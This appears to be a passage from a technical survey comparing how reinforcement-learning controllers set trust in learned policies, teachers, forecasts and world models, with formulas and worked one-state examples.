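A running average is a compromise between remembering one step and remembering all of them. Alinejad, Wang and Atia (2026), in *CADENT*, use one for a student that learns a new task with guidance from a teacher, a policy from a related task. For every state and action, the student keeps an average $V$ of the size of its temporal-difference errors and turns it into trust in its own value estimate:

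$$V\leftarrow(1-\eta)V+\eta|\delta|,\qquad \omega=\frac{1}{1+e^{k(V-\theta)}}.$$

Here $\eta$ is the weight of the newest error, $\theta$ is the average error at which trust is one half, and $k$ sets how sharply trust changes around that point. The student then changes its value estimate in proportion to $\omega\delta+(1-\omega)G$, where $G$ is the teacher's guidance. The guidance combines a push towards the teacher's choices with a reward for reaching milestones that the teacher found valuable.

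In CORE-RL, large temporal-difference errors shift weight from the learned policy to the baseline. In CADENT, they shift weight from the student to the teacher, which has no worst-case guarantee and may be badly wrong about the new task. The student never measures the teacher's errors. Trust affects only what the student learns, because the student acts on its own values except when it explores at random.

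This rule can also assign too much trust when errors are small. The averages and the student's values both start at zero. In a task with rewards only at the end, the first rewards are also zero, so the first errors are zero. If $\theta$ is positive, the student then trusts its own values most before it has learned anything. Alinejad and colleagues describe the opposite pattern, in which large early errors give the teacher control. Which pattern occurs depends on the rewards and on $\theta$.

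Alinejad and colleagues tested the method on four simulated tasks with five runs each, and report that it needed 40–60% fewer interactions than the alternatives to reach the same performance. In a warehouse task, the teacher had trained on a 6-by-8 layout and the student worked in a 10-by-12 one. In another task, collecting wood and making tools on a 25-by-25 grid, they also tried fixing trust at 0.5. The student still learned quickly at first but ended with a worse policy than with adaptive trust. This is direct evidence that adapting trust helps, although it covers only one task and one fixed value. They also prove a limit on the size of each update but leave convergence as an open problem.

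CADENT's formula could also mix actions, with $\omega$ as the trust coefficient. In the one-state example with $\eta=0.1$, $k=10$ and $\theta=1.5$, the results are nearly the opposite of CORE-RL's. With a perfect estimate and noise of $+1$ or $-1$, the average error size is 1 and trust is about 0.99. In the shifted environment without noise, the error starts at 2, and the average rises until trust begins to fall. The error is $4u-2$, so it shrinks as trust falls, and trust settles at about 0.83. The cost settles at 2.67 per step, not much below the learned policy's 3.

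Some mistakes in the forecasts don't change the average size of the errors. Suppose that the forecasts are too low by 0.5 at every step and the noise is again $+1$ or $-1$. The errors are then $1.5$ and $-0.5$, with an average size of 1, the same as for correct forecasts, so no choice of $\theta$ can separate the two cases, however long the run.

Averaging the signed errors would separate the wrong forecasts from the correct ones. The average would approach 0.5 for the wrong forecasts and 0 for the correct ones, with a standard deviation of about 0.23 due to noise. But good surprises would then restore trust in a bad policy, as they do in PROP. With $\theta=1$ and the other settings unchanged, trust in the shifted environment would settle at about 0.73.

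### Arbitration between two learning systems in people

Neuroscientists use similar formulas to describe how the brain divides control between two ways of learning. A model-free system learns from experience how good each action tends to be, much as Q-learning does. A model-based system learns how actions change the world and uses this to plan. *Neural computations underlying arbitration between model-based and model-free learning* (Lee, Shimojo and O'Doherty, 2014) presents evidence for a mechanism that gives each system control according to how reliable its predictions are.

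*Neurocomputational model of compulsivity* applies a model with model-free and model-based systems to obsessive-compulsive disorder. It calculates the model-free system's uncertainty from the absolute size of past reward-prediction errors, which are temporal-difference errors, and the model-based system's uncertainty from a Bayesian estimate based on errors in predicting the next state. *Model-based and model-free pain avoidance learning* uses the same approach for choices that lead to pain or reward.

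There is also causal evidence for such a mechanism. In *Neurostimulation Reveals Context-Dependent Arbitration Between Model-Based and Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, researchers applied weak electrical currents over a part of the left prefrontal cortex that earlier work had linked to the reliability of both systems. Excitatory and inhibitory currents shifted control in opposite directions. Reliability is probably not the only influence, since *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty in the arbitration* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2019) reports that task difficulty also matters.

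This model checks both systems, whereas PROP and CORE-RL check only the learned policy. A controller could check both policies if the baseline came with forecasts of its own costs. Noise that affected both sets of forecasts equally would then favour neither policy.

But accurate forecasts do not make a policy good. In the matching environment, the learned policy would correctly forecast a cost of 1 per step and the baseline would correctly forecast 3. A rule based only on reliability would give them equal trust and lose 1 per step, so a controller would have to compare the forecast costs as well as the errors. This is less of a problem for the two systems in the brain, because both estimate the value of the same available actions.

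### Trust in imagined futures

All of these rules detect an error only after the controller has acted. *Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) sets trust before the agent acts. A world model is a learned simulator in which an agent imagines the results of its actions. Errors build up along an imagined future because each prediction starts from the previous predicted state.

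For each imagined step, Wen and colleagues compute a doubt of $W/(W+S)$, where $W$ is a constant and $S$ is the amount of evidence behind the prediction. In the ideal case, $S$ is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state. With $W=2$, eight tries give a doubt of 0.2, and an action the agent has never tried in that state has a doubt of 1. A neural network cannot keep an exact count, so training lowers its estimate of $S$ wherever experience does not support it.

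Trust in a step is essentially one minus the doubt, and trust in an imagined future is the product of the trust in each of its steps. In one of the paper's examples, two consecutive steps each have a doubt of 0.4. Trust falls to 0.61 after the first and 0.37 after the second, and stays there even though the later steps are familiar. The agent learns less from the later part of that future and relies more on its critic's value estimate.

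The trust formula contains no temporal-difference error. A related error appears only in a theorem about the bias of the agent's learning target. If the critic is exact, the size of this bias is at most

$$\sum_{j=0}^{H-1}\gamma^j\nu^j C_j\,b_j,$$

where $H$ is the number of imagined steps, $\gamma$ is the discount factor, $\nu$ is a fixed share of the future that the agent keeps at each step, and $C_j$ is the trust that remains after $j$ steps. The error $b_j$ is the largest gap between two one-step value calculations, one using the world model and the other the real environment. Both calculations use the true value function, so the agent can never compute $b_j$.

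When the critic is wrong by up to $\Delta_v$, reducing trust in a step improves the corresponding bound only if a weighted average of the world model's later errors exceeds $(1-\gamma)\Delta_v$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and a critic that is off by 100, this threshold is 1. Reducing trust in the world model therefore helps only if the critic is more reliable than the model's later predictions, just as reducing trust in a learned policy helps only if the baseline is better.

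Wen and colleagues also tested whether prediction errors could serve as a warning. They trained four world models in a maze, then opened a room that had been sealed during training and compared readings there with readings in familiar places. A score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means the reading is always higher in the new room. Doubt scored between 0.77 and 0.96. The error in predicting the next image scored between 0.10 and 0.50, so for most of the models it was usually lower in the new room. The room had the same walls as the rest of the maze, which made it easy to predict. The models predicted images, not costs, but a critic's errors might be small in an unfamiliar place for a similar reason.

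In one pair of runs with identical networks, an agent that turned back when doubt stayed high reached its goal in 190 steps, while an agent that ignored doubt took 362. The benefit was smaller in Crafter, a survival game, where choosing actions by trust reduced deaths from 4.08 to 3.80 per 1,000 steps.

Doubt measures how little experience an agent has, not whether it is wrong. In the one-state example, the shifted environment looks exactly like the matching one. An agent trained in the matching environment would have plenty of evidence for $u=1$ and almost no doubt, but the first temporal-difference error would reveal the change. Doubt is more useful for actions the controller has not tried, which temporal-difference errors cannot test.

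### Errors that train the weights

Some recent work uses a critic's errors to train a system that assigns trust. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines several value estimates, each with a different discount factor. A small network weights these estimates in each state and trains on the squared temporal-difference error of the mixture. If training also adjusts the forecast from the new state, random transitions can shift weight toward estimates that vary little, even if they are less accurate.

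*C-TRAIL* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2026) learns how much a driving planner should trust advice from a language model. One of its training losses multiplies trust by the squared difference between the predicted value and the total reward that followed, so training lowers trust where the predictions were wrong. On its own, this loss would push trust towards zero everywhere, but a second loss raises trust when the advice leads to better actions. Since the first loss uses the total reward, bad luck at any later step can also reduce trust.

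During driving, C-TRAIL updates trust from the observed vehicles and rewards rather than from this value error. When Cui and colleagues replaced 40% of the language model's statements about nearby vehicles with random wrong ones, trust fell from 0.87 to 0.43 within six steps. Trust fell because the statements didn't match the observed vehicles, so the test provides no evidence on whether value errors work as a warning.

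*Soft Switching Expert Policies for Controlling Systems with Uncertain Parameters* (2025) weights several expert policies according to errors in predicting the next state, and it uses no critic. Its guarantee covers those prediction errors but does not imply that the controlled system is stable or performs well.

### The rules compared

The trust levels in the table are for the one-state example with the settings above. "Noise" means the matching environment with the random surcharge, where full trust is best. "Shift" means the shifted environment without noise, where zero trust is best.

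| Rule | Errors | Memory | Response to noise | Response to shift | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PROP | Signed | Whole run | Average trust tends to 0.5, with long periods near 0 or 1 | Average trust tends to 0.5 | Consistency and robustness, with gaps in both proofs |
| CORE-RL (Cheng and colleagues) | Absolute | Latest step | Trust stays near 0.15 | Trust settles near 0.125 | Stability, but the adaptive formula has the same limit as full trust |
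| CADENT's formula, used to mix actions (Alinejad and colleagues) | Absolute | Running average | Trust near 0.99 if $\theta$ is well above the average noise | Trust settles near 0.83 | Limit on each learning update in CADENT itself, none for mixing actions |
| Human arbitration (Lee and colleagues) | Absolute, for the model-free system | Past errors | Control moves away from the system with noisier predictions | Control moves to the system that still predicts well | None, since the model describes behaviour |
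| Trust in imagined futures (Wen and colleagues) | None, uses evidence from experience | Product over the steps of each imagined future | Trust stays high where experience is plentiful | Trust stays high if the changed environment looks familiar | Bound on the bias of the learning target |

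## Setting trust from other information

PROP needs no model of the environment, but the errors it uses to assess forecasts reflect chance as well as bad forecasts. A controller with more information can assess the forecasts with less interference from chance, or limit its losses without assessing them. This information may be the environment's dynamics, experience from many runs, a set of possible environments, or a limit on how fast costs can rise.

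### Known laws of motion

Suppose the controller knows how the state moves, apart from a disturbance $w_t$:

$$x_{t+1}=Ax_t+Bu_t+w_t.$$

The controller is given the matrices $A$ and $B$ and the weights $Q$ and $R$ of a quadratic cost, $x^\top Qx+u^\top Ru$. Before the run, it also receives a forecast $\widehat w_t$ of every disturbance. After each step, it can calculate the actual disturbance exactly by subtracting $Ax_t+Bu_t$ from the new state.

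*Robustness and Consistency in Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted Predictions* uses this comparison to set trust. The baseline is $u_t=-Kx_t$, the regulator from the robot tests, which ignores the forecasts. The full controller adds a correction for the disturbances still to come, and the trust coefficient scales that correction:

$$u_t=-Kx_t-\lambda_t\,(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top\sum_{\tau=t}^{T-1}(F^\top)^{\tau-t}P\,\widehat w_\tau.$$

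Here $F=A-BK$ describes how the state moves under the baseline, and $x^\top Px$ is the baseline's remaining cost from state $x$ if no more disturbances occur. Powers of $F$ shrink, so disturbances more distant in time get less weight.

In one dimension, with $A=B=1$ and a cost of $x^2+2u^2$, the formulas give $P=2$ and $K=F=0.5$. If the forecast is always 0.5, the rule is $u=-0.5x-0.5\lambda$, except near the end of the run. Zero trust and full trust give the two policies from the earlier example of a disturbance that reverses.

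The loss compared with a controller that knew every disturbance in advance has an exact formula. In the example, with a constant disturbance $w$, it is $4(w-0.5\lambda)^2$ per step. The self-tuning rule picks the $\lambda$ that would have minimised this kind of loss over the steps so far:

$$\lambda_t=\frac{\sum_{s<t}\eta_s(w)^\top H\,\eta_s(\widehat w)}{\sum_{s<t}\eta_s(\widehat w)^\top H\,\eta_s(\widehat w)},\qquad \eta_s(w)=\sum_{\tau=s}^{t-1}(F^\top)^{\tau-s}Pw_\tau,$$

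where $H=B(R+B^\top PB)^{-1}B^\top$. This is the slope of a regression line through the origin, with the actual disturbances on one axis and the forecasts on the other. The matrices weight the disturbances by their effect on the cost. If the forecast is 0.5 and the disturbance is always 0.3, the slope is 0.6 from the first calculation, at step 2, and the loss per step drops to zero. Partial trust is the best choice here because the forecast is partly right.

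This check has two advantages over temporal-difference errors. The controller learns the actual disturbance whatever action it takes, so acting cautiously does not hide the learned policy's mistakes. Noise also averages out. Suppose each disturbance is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the forecast is always the mean, 0.5. Full trust is then best, and the slope's random error causes an expected loss of about $1/t$ at step $t$. The total is about 10 over 10,000 steps, whereas PROP's loss from noise grows at least in proportion to the number of steps.

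The paper also describes a simpler rule, which adds up the sizes of the forecast errors, $\|\widehat w_t-w_t\|$, and permanently ignores the forecasts once the sum reaches a threshold. This rule is 1-consistent, and its robustness approaches the best ratio that any controller without forecasts can achieve. Li and colleagues claim much the same two guarantees for PROP, but under this simpler rule perfect forecasts give an error of exactly zero at every step, regardless of chance, so the threshold can be arbitrarily small. The paper nevertheless calls the rule unsatisfying, because with a tiny threshold a single tiny error makes the controller ignore the forecasts permanently.

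### How good the self-tuning guarantee is

Let $\mathrm{OPT}$ be the lowest possible cost in hindsight, and let $\varepsilon$ now be a weighted sum of squared errors in the disturbance forecasts. The self-tuning rule's total cost is at most $\mathrm{OPT}$ times

$$1+2\|H\|\,\frac{\varepsilon}{\mathrm{OPT}+C\varepsilon}+O\!\left(\frac{(\mu(w)+\mu(\widehat w))^2}{\mathrm{OPT}}\right),$$

where $C$ is a constant that depends on the system. The middle term is zero for perfect forecasts and never exceeds $2\|H\|/C$, however bad they are.

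The last term is a serious limitation. $\mu(w)$ is the sum, over all gaps $k$, of the largest difference between two disturbances $k$ steps apart. If the disturbance changes once from 0.5 to $-0.5$ during a 100-step run, every gap contributes 1 and $\mu(w)$ is 99. The optimal cost is about 50, so the last term is about 200 times a hidden constant.

The rule itself also reacts slowly to such a change. If the forecast stays at 0.5 and the change comes at step 50, trust is still about 0.67 ten steps later and reaches zero only at the end of the run. Like PROP's running total, the regression gives old evidence nearly the same weight as new.

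The theorem also assumes that every $\lambda_t$ is between 0 and 1, which the formula does not ensure. With a forecast of 0.5 and a disturbance of $-0.5$, the formula gives $\lambda=-1$. This reverses the correction, which is optimal here because a forecast that always has the wrong sign is inaccurate but very informative. *Maximizing the Value of Predictions in Control* (Lin, Yeh and colleagues, 2025) develops this point for random disturbances. It defines a prediction's power as how much the best possible use of the prediction lowers the cost compared with ignoring it. This power depends on how predictions and disturbances vary together, not on accuracy alone.

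In tests, the self-tuning rule did better than its theorem guarantees. One test used a robot with the same laws of motion as in the PROP experiments, following a cloud-shaped path that repeats every 60 steps. On such a path $\mu$ keeps growing with the length of the run, so the guarantee is weak. Yet the rule performed nearly as well as the best of several fixed trust levels, chosen in hindsight, for both small and large forecast errors. The rule also did well at balancing a pole on a cart, although the controller used a linear model of a nonlinear system.

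*Disentangling Linear Quadratic Control with Untrusted ML Predictions* (Li, Liu and Yue, 2024) extends this approach by modeling disturbances as combinations of hidden components and forecasting those components. Its policy, DISC, learns how much to trust the forecasts during the run. DISC is near-optimal when the forecasts are precise, and its competitive ratio still has a worst-case bound when they are not.

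*Learning-Augmented Control* covers nonlinear systems with constraints. The controller must know the form of the dynamics, and it learns the true values of their unknown parameters one step late. It plans $k$ steps ahead, so it can only fully judge a decision $k$ steps later. The method handles this delay by treating the choice of trust as $k$ interleaved learning problems. It also replaces the choice of the best past $\lambda$ with more gradual updates, which removes the troublesome $\mu$ from the guarantee. For linear systems with quadratic costs, the limit on the ratio becomes

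$$1+O\!\left(\frac{\|\varepsilon\|}{\|\varepsilon\|+\sqrt{T\log T}}\right)+o(1),$$

where $\|\varepsilon\|$ is the overall size of the prediction errors. The ratio therefore tends to 1 if the errors grow more slowly than $\sqrt{T\log T}$, so the predictions need not be perfect. The practical gain is less clear. In the paper's opening comparison, both the new method and the older self-tuning rule have low costs when errors are small and stay close to the baseline when they are large.

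### Many runs in the same environment

A learner that can repeat the task does not need to know the laws of motion. Golowich and Moitra use value estimates to reduce how much such a learner has to explore. They work with rewards, but the main condition is easy to restate for costs. The estimate must not overstate the cost of the best action $u^*$ in any state at any step:

$$\widetilde Q_t(x,u^*)\le Q^*_t(x,u^*).$$

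They call such an estimate a distillation of the optimal values. Other actions may look equally good or better, so the learner cannot tell from the condition which action is best.

An estimate that violates this condition for only one action can be useless. Suppose there are 100 actions, of which one earns an average reward of 1 and the rest earn 0.995. An estimate of 0.995 for every action is wrong only about the best action, but it doesn't show which action that is. The learner's regret is of the order of $100/0.005=20{,}000$, the same as with no estimate. If the estimate is wrong only about one of the inferior actions, the regret is of the order of $1/0.005=200$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

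The remaining cost of learning depends on the fooling set $\mathcal F$. In terms of costs, this set contains every combination of state, action and step whose forecast is below the true optimal value of the state. It also contains inferior actions whose forecasts equal that value. With $M$ state-action pairs, runs of $T$ steps and $N$ steps in all, the bound on total regret improves from

$$\widetilde O\big(\sqrt{T^5MN}\big)\quad\text{to}\quad\widetilde O\big(\sqrt{T^5|\mathcal F|N}\big),$$

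where $\widetilde O$ also hides logarithmic factors. If there are 1,000 state-action pairs and the fooling set has 10 members, the bound falls by a factor of 10. A second bound applies when the best action is clearly better than the others, and it grows only with powers of $\log N$.

A learner cannot tell in advance whether its estimate meets the condition. Golowich and Moitra therefore make it explore each state first, by trying actions whose values are still uncertain and eliminating those that are clearly inferior. Once the uncertainty in a state is low enough, the learner corrects the forecasts with what it has observed and chooses the remaining action with the best forecast. It can stop exploring different states at different times, but it never resumes exploring a state once it has stopped.

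Trust therefore starts at zero and rises, whereas PROP starts with full trust. This difference matters in the shifted environment of the one-state example. There the estimate overstates the cost of the baseline's action, so the estimate is not a distillation, and PROP never settles on that action. A learner that explored both actions would find that the baseline's is better and retain that information.

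A parameter $\phi$ sets the amount of exploration. The exploration term in the good case is proportional to $\sqrt\phi$, and the bound for arbitrary estimates is proportional to $1/\sqrt\phi$. Lowering $\phi$ from 1 to 0.01 makes the exploration term 10 times smaller and the bound for arbitrary estimates 10 times larger. Someone has to choose $\phi$ before learning starts, much as with fixed trust.

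The theorem also requires $N$ to exceed $MT^4/\phi$. With 1,000 state-action pairs, runs of 10 steps and $\phi=0.01$, $N$ must exceed a billion steps, or 100 million runs. Golowich and Moitra did not try to optimise the dependence on run length, so a real learner may need far fewer steps.

### A set of possible environments

A controller with only one run can still plan carefully if it knows which environments are possible. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to this approach, defines an uncertainty set that contains all plausible transition probabilities, such as those consistent with past data. The robust policy has the best worst-case performance over this set.

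*Plan for the Worst With Advice* (2025) argues that this is too conservative and adds a prediction of the actual transition probabilities. Consistency then measures the policy's performance if the prediction is right, and robustness measures its performance in the worst environment in the set. The method computes Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no other policy is better on one measure without being worse on the other.

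The two actions from the first section show the trade-off. Action A costs 2 and leads to a state with a remaining cost of 4 or 10. Action B always costs 8 in total. Suppose the prediction gives the bad state a probability of 0.2, but any probability from 0.2 to 0.8 is possible:

| Action | Expected cost if the prediction is right | Worst expected cost | First cost relative to the best | Second cost relative to the best |
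|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7.2 | 10.8 | 1 | 1.35 |
| B | 8 | 8 | 1.11 | 1 |

Both actions are Pareto-optimal. The paper also gives a procedure for choosing among such policies to make the worse of the two measures as good as possible. Using the ratios in the table as the measures, this means choosing B, whose larger ratio is 1.11, compared with 1.35 for A.

Under standard assumptions about the set, the optimal policies are deterministic and stationary, so their actions depend only on the current state. Such a policy does not take past errors into account, so trust in the prediction stays fixed during the run, even if the bad state keeps occurring after action A.

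The guarantee covers only environments in the set, and a set large enough to include everything may allow little use of the prediction. In the basic robust model, the transition probabilities stay the same throughout the run, so a process that changes over time needs an extended version. PROP needs no such set, but its guarantee is much harder to prove.

### A cost limit at every step

Yang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Anytime-Competitive Reinforcement Learning with Policy Prior*, set trust by how much extra cost the controller can still afford. Their controller tries to maximise a reward while keeping a separate cost close to the baseline's. If $J_n$ is its cost over the first $n$ steps and $\bar J_n$ is what the baseline would have cost under the same random events, it must ensure that

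$$J_n\le(1+r)\,\bar J_n+nb$$

at every step of every run. The user chooses the allowances $r$ and $b$. This is much stricter than a limit on the ratio of expectations, which applies only on average.

$\bar J_n$ depends on states that the baseline would have visited, which the controller never sees. Yang and colleagues therefore assume that the controller knows a minimum cost per step, $c_{\min}$, and upper limits on how fast costs, next states and the baseline's actions can change. It must also know how quickly the baseline corrects a deviation. This self-correction resembles the Wasserstein robustness that PROP needs, but it has to hold in every run, and the controller has to know its rate. Cautious values for these constants are safe but restrict the controller more.

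From these constants the controller calculates $\Gamma_n$, the greatest total cost that a deviation of size 1 at step $n$ can cause over the rest of the run. It keeps an allowance $D_n$, which starts at $rc_{\min}+b$, and chooses its action by the same projection as PROP, with a trust budget of $D_n/\Gamma_n$. After a deviation of $d_n$, the new allowance is

$$D_{n+1}=rc_{\min}+b+\max\{D_n-\Gamma_nd_n,\;S_n\}.$$

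The first option subtracts the greatest harm the deviation could do. The second uses the costs observed so far. $S_n$ is the room left under the limit, assuming that the baseline would have cost as little as the known constants allow and that earlier deviations will still do their greatest possible harm.

In the one-state example, $\Gamma_n=2$ and $c_{\min}=1$. With $r=0.2$ and $b=0$, the first budget is 0.1. The budget stays at 0.1 in the shifted environment, where the controller's cost per step is 1.2, exactly 20% more than the baseline's. Unused allowance accumulates, so after following the baseline for nine steps, the controller could follow the learned policy fully for one step.

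In the matching environment, this protection keeps the controller from getting close to the learned policy's cost of 1 per step. Trust rises to 0.26 at the second step and then settles near 0.21, where the cost is 2.57 per step. The baseline would have cost 3, but the controller cannot determine this from the information it has. It has only the bound that the cost changes by at most 2 per unit of action, which allows the baseline's cost to be as low as 2.14.

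Slow recovery makes the restriction much tighter. Suppose deviations also affect the next state one for one, and the baseline always takes the same action. If deviations halve at every step, $\Gamma_n$ is about 6 over a long run. If they shrink by only 1% a step, $\Gamma_n$ is about 200, and the first budget is more than 30 times smaller than with halving.

Yang and colleagues also train the learned policy with the projection in place, so that it learns how best to use its allowance. They prove that over many runs its average reward approaches the best that this kind of controller can achieve. That may still be below the unrestricted optimum, however long the policy trains. The cost limit holds from the first run, however bad the learned policy is. In a simulation of data centre scheduling, where the cost measured quality of service, the controller never broke the limit, while ordinary and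 constrained reinforcement learning sometimes did.

Trust changes during the run, but the controller never checks whether the learned policy's forecasts are right. Using the smaller of this budget and PROP's would add that check, since temporal-difference errors could then lower trust further. The cost limit would still hold because it depends only on staying within the allowance. In the shifted environment, this combination would cost at most 1.2 per step on average instead of PROP's 2. In the matching environment, it would cost about 2.57 instead of 1, so a user would have to value the limit highly to accept it.
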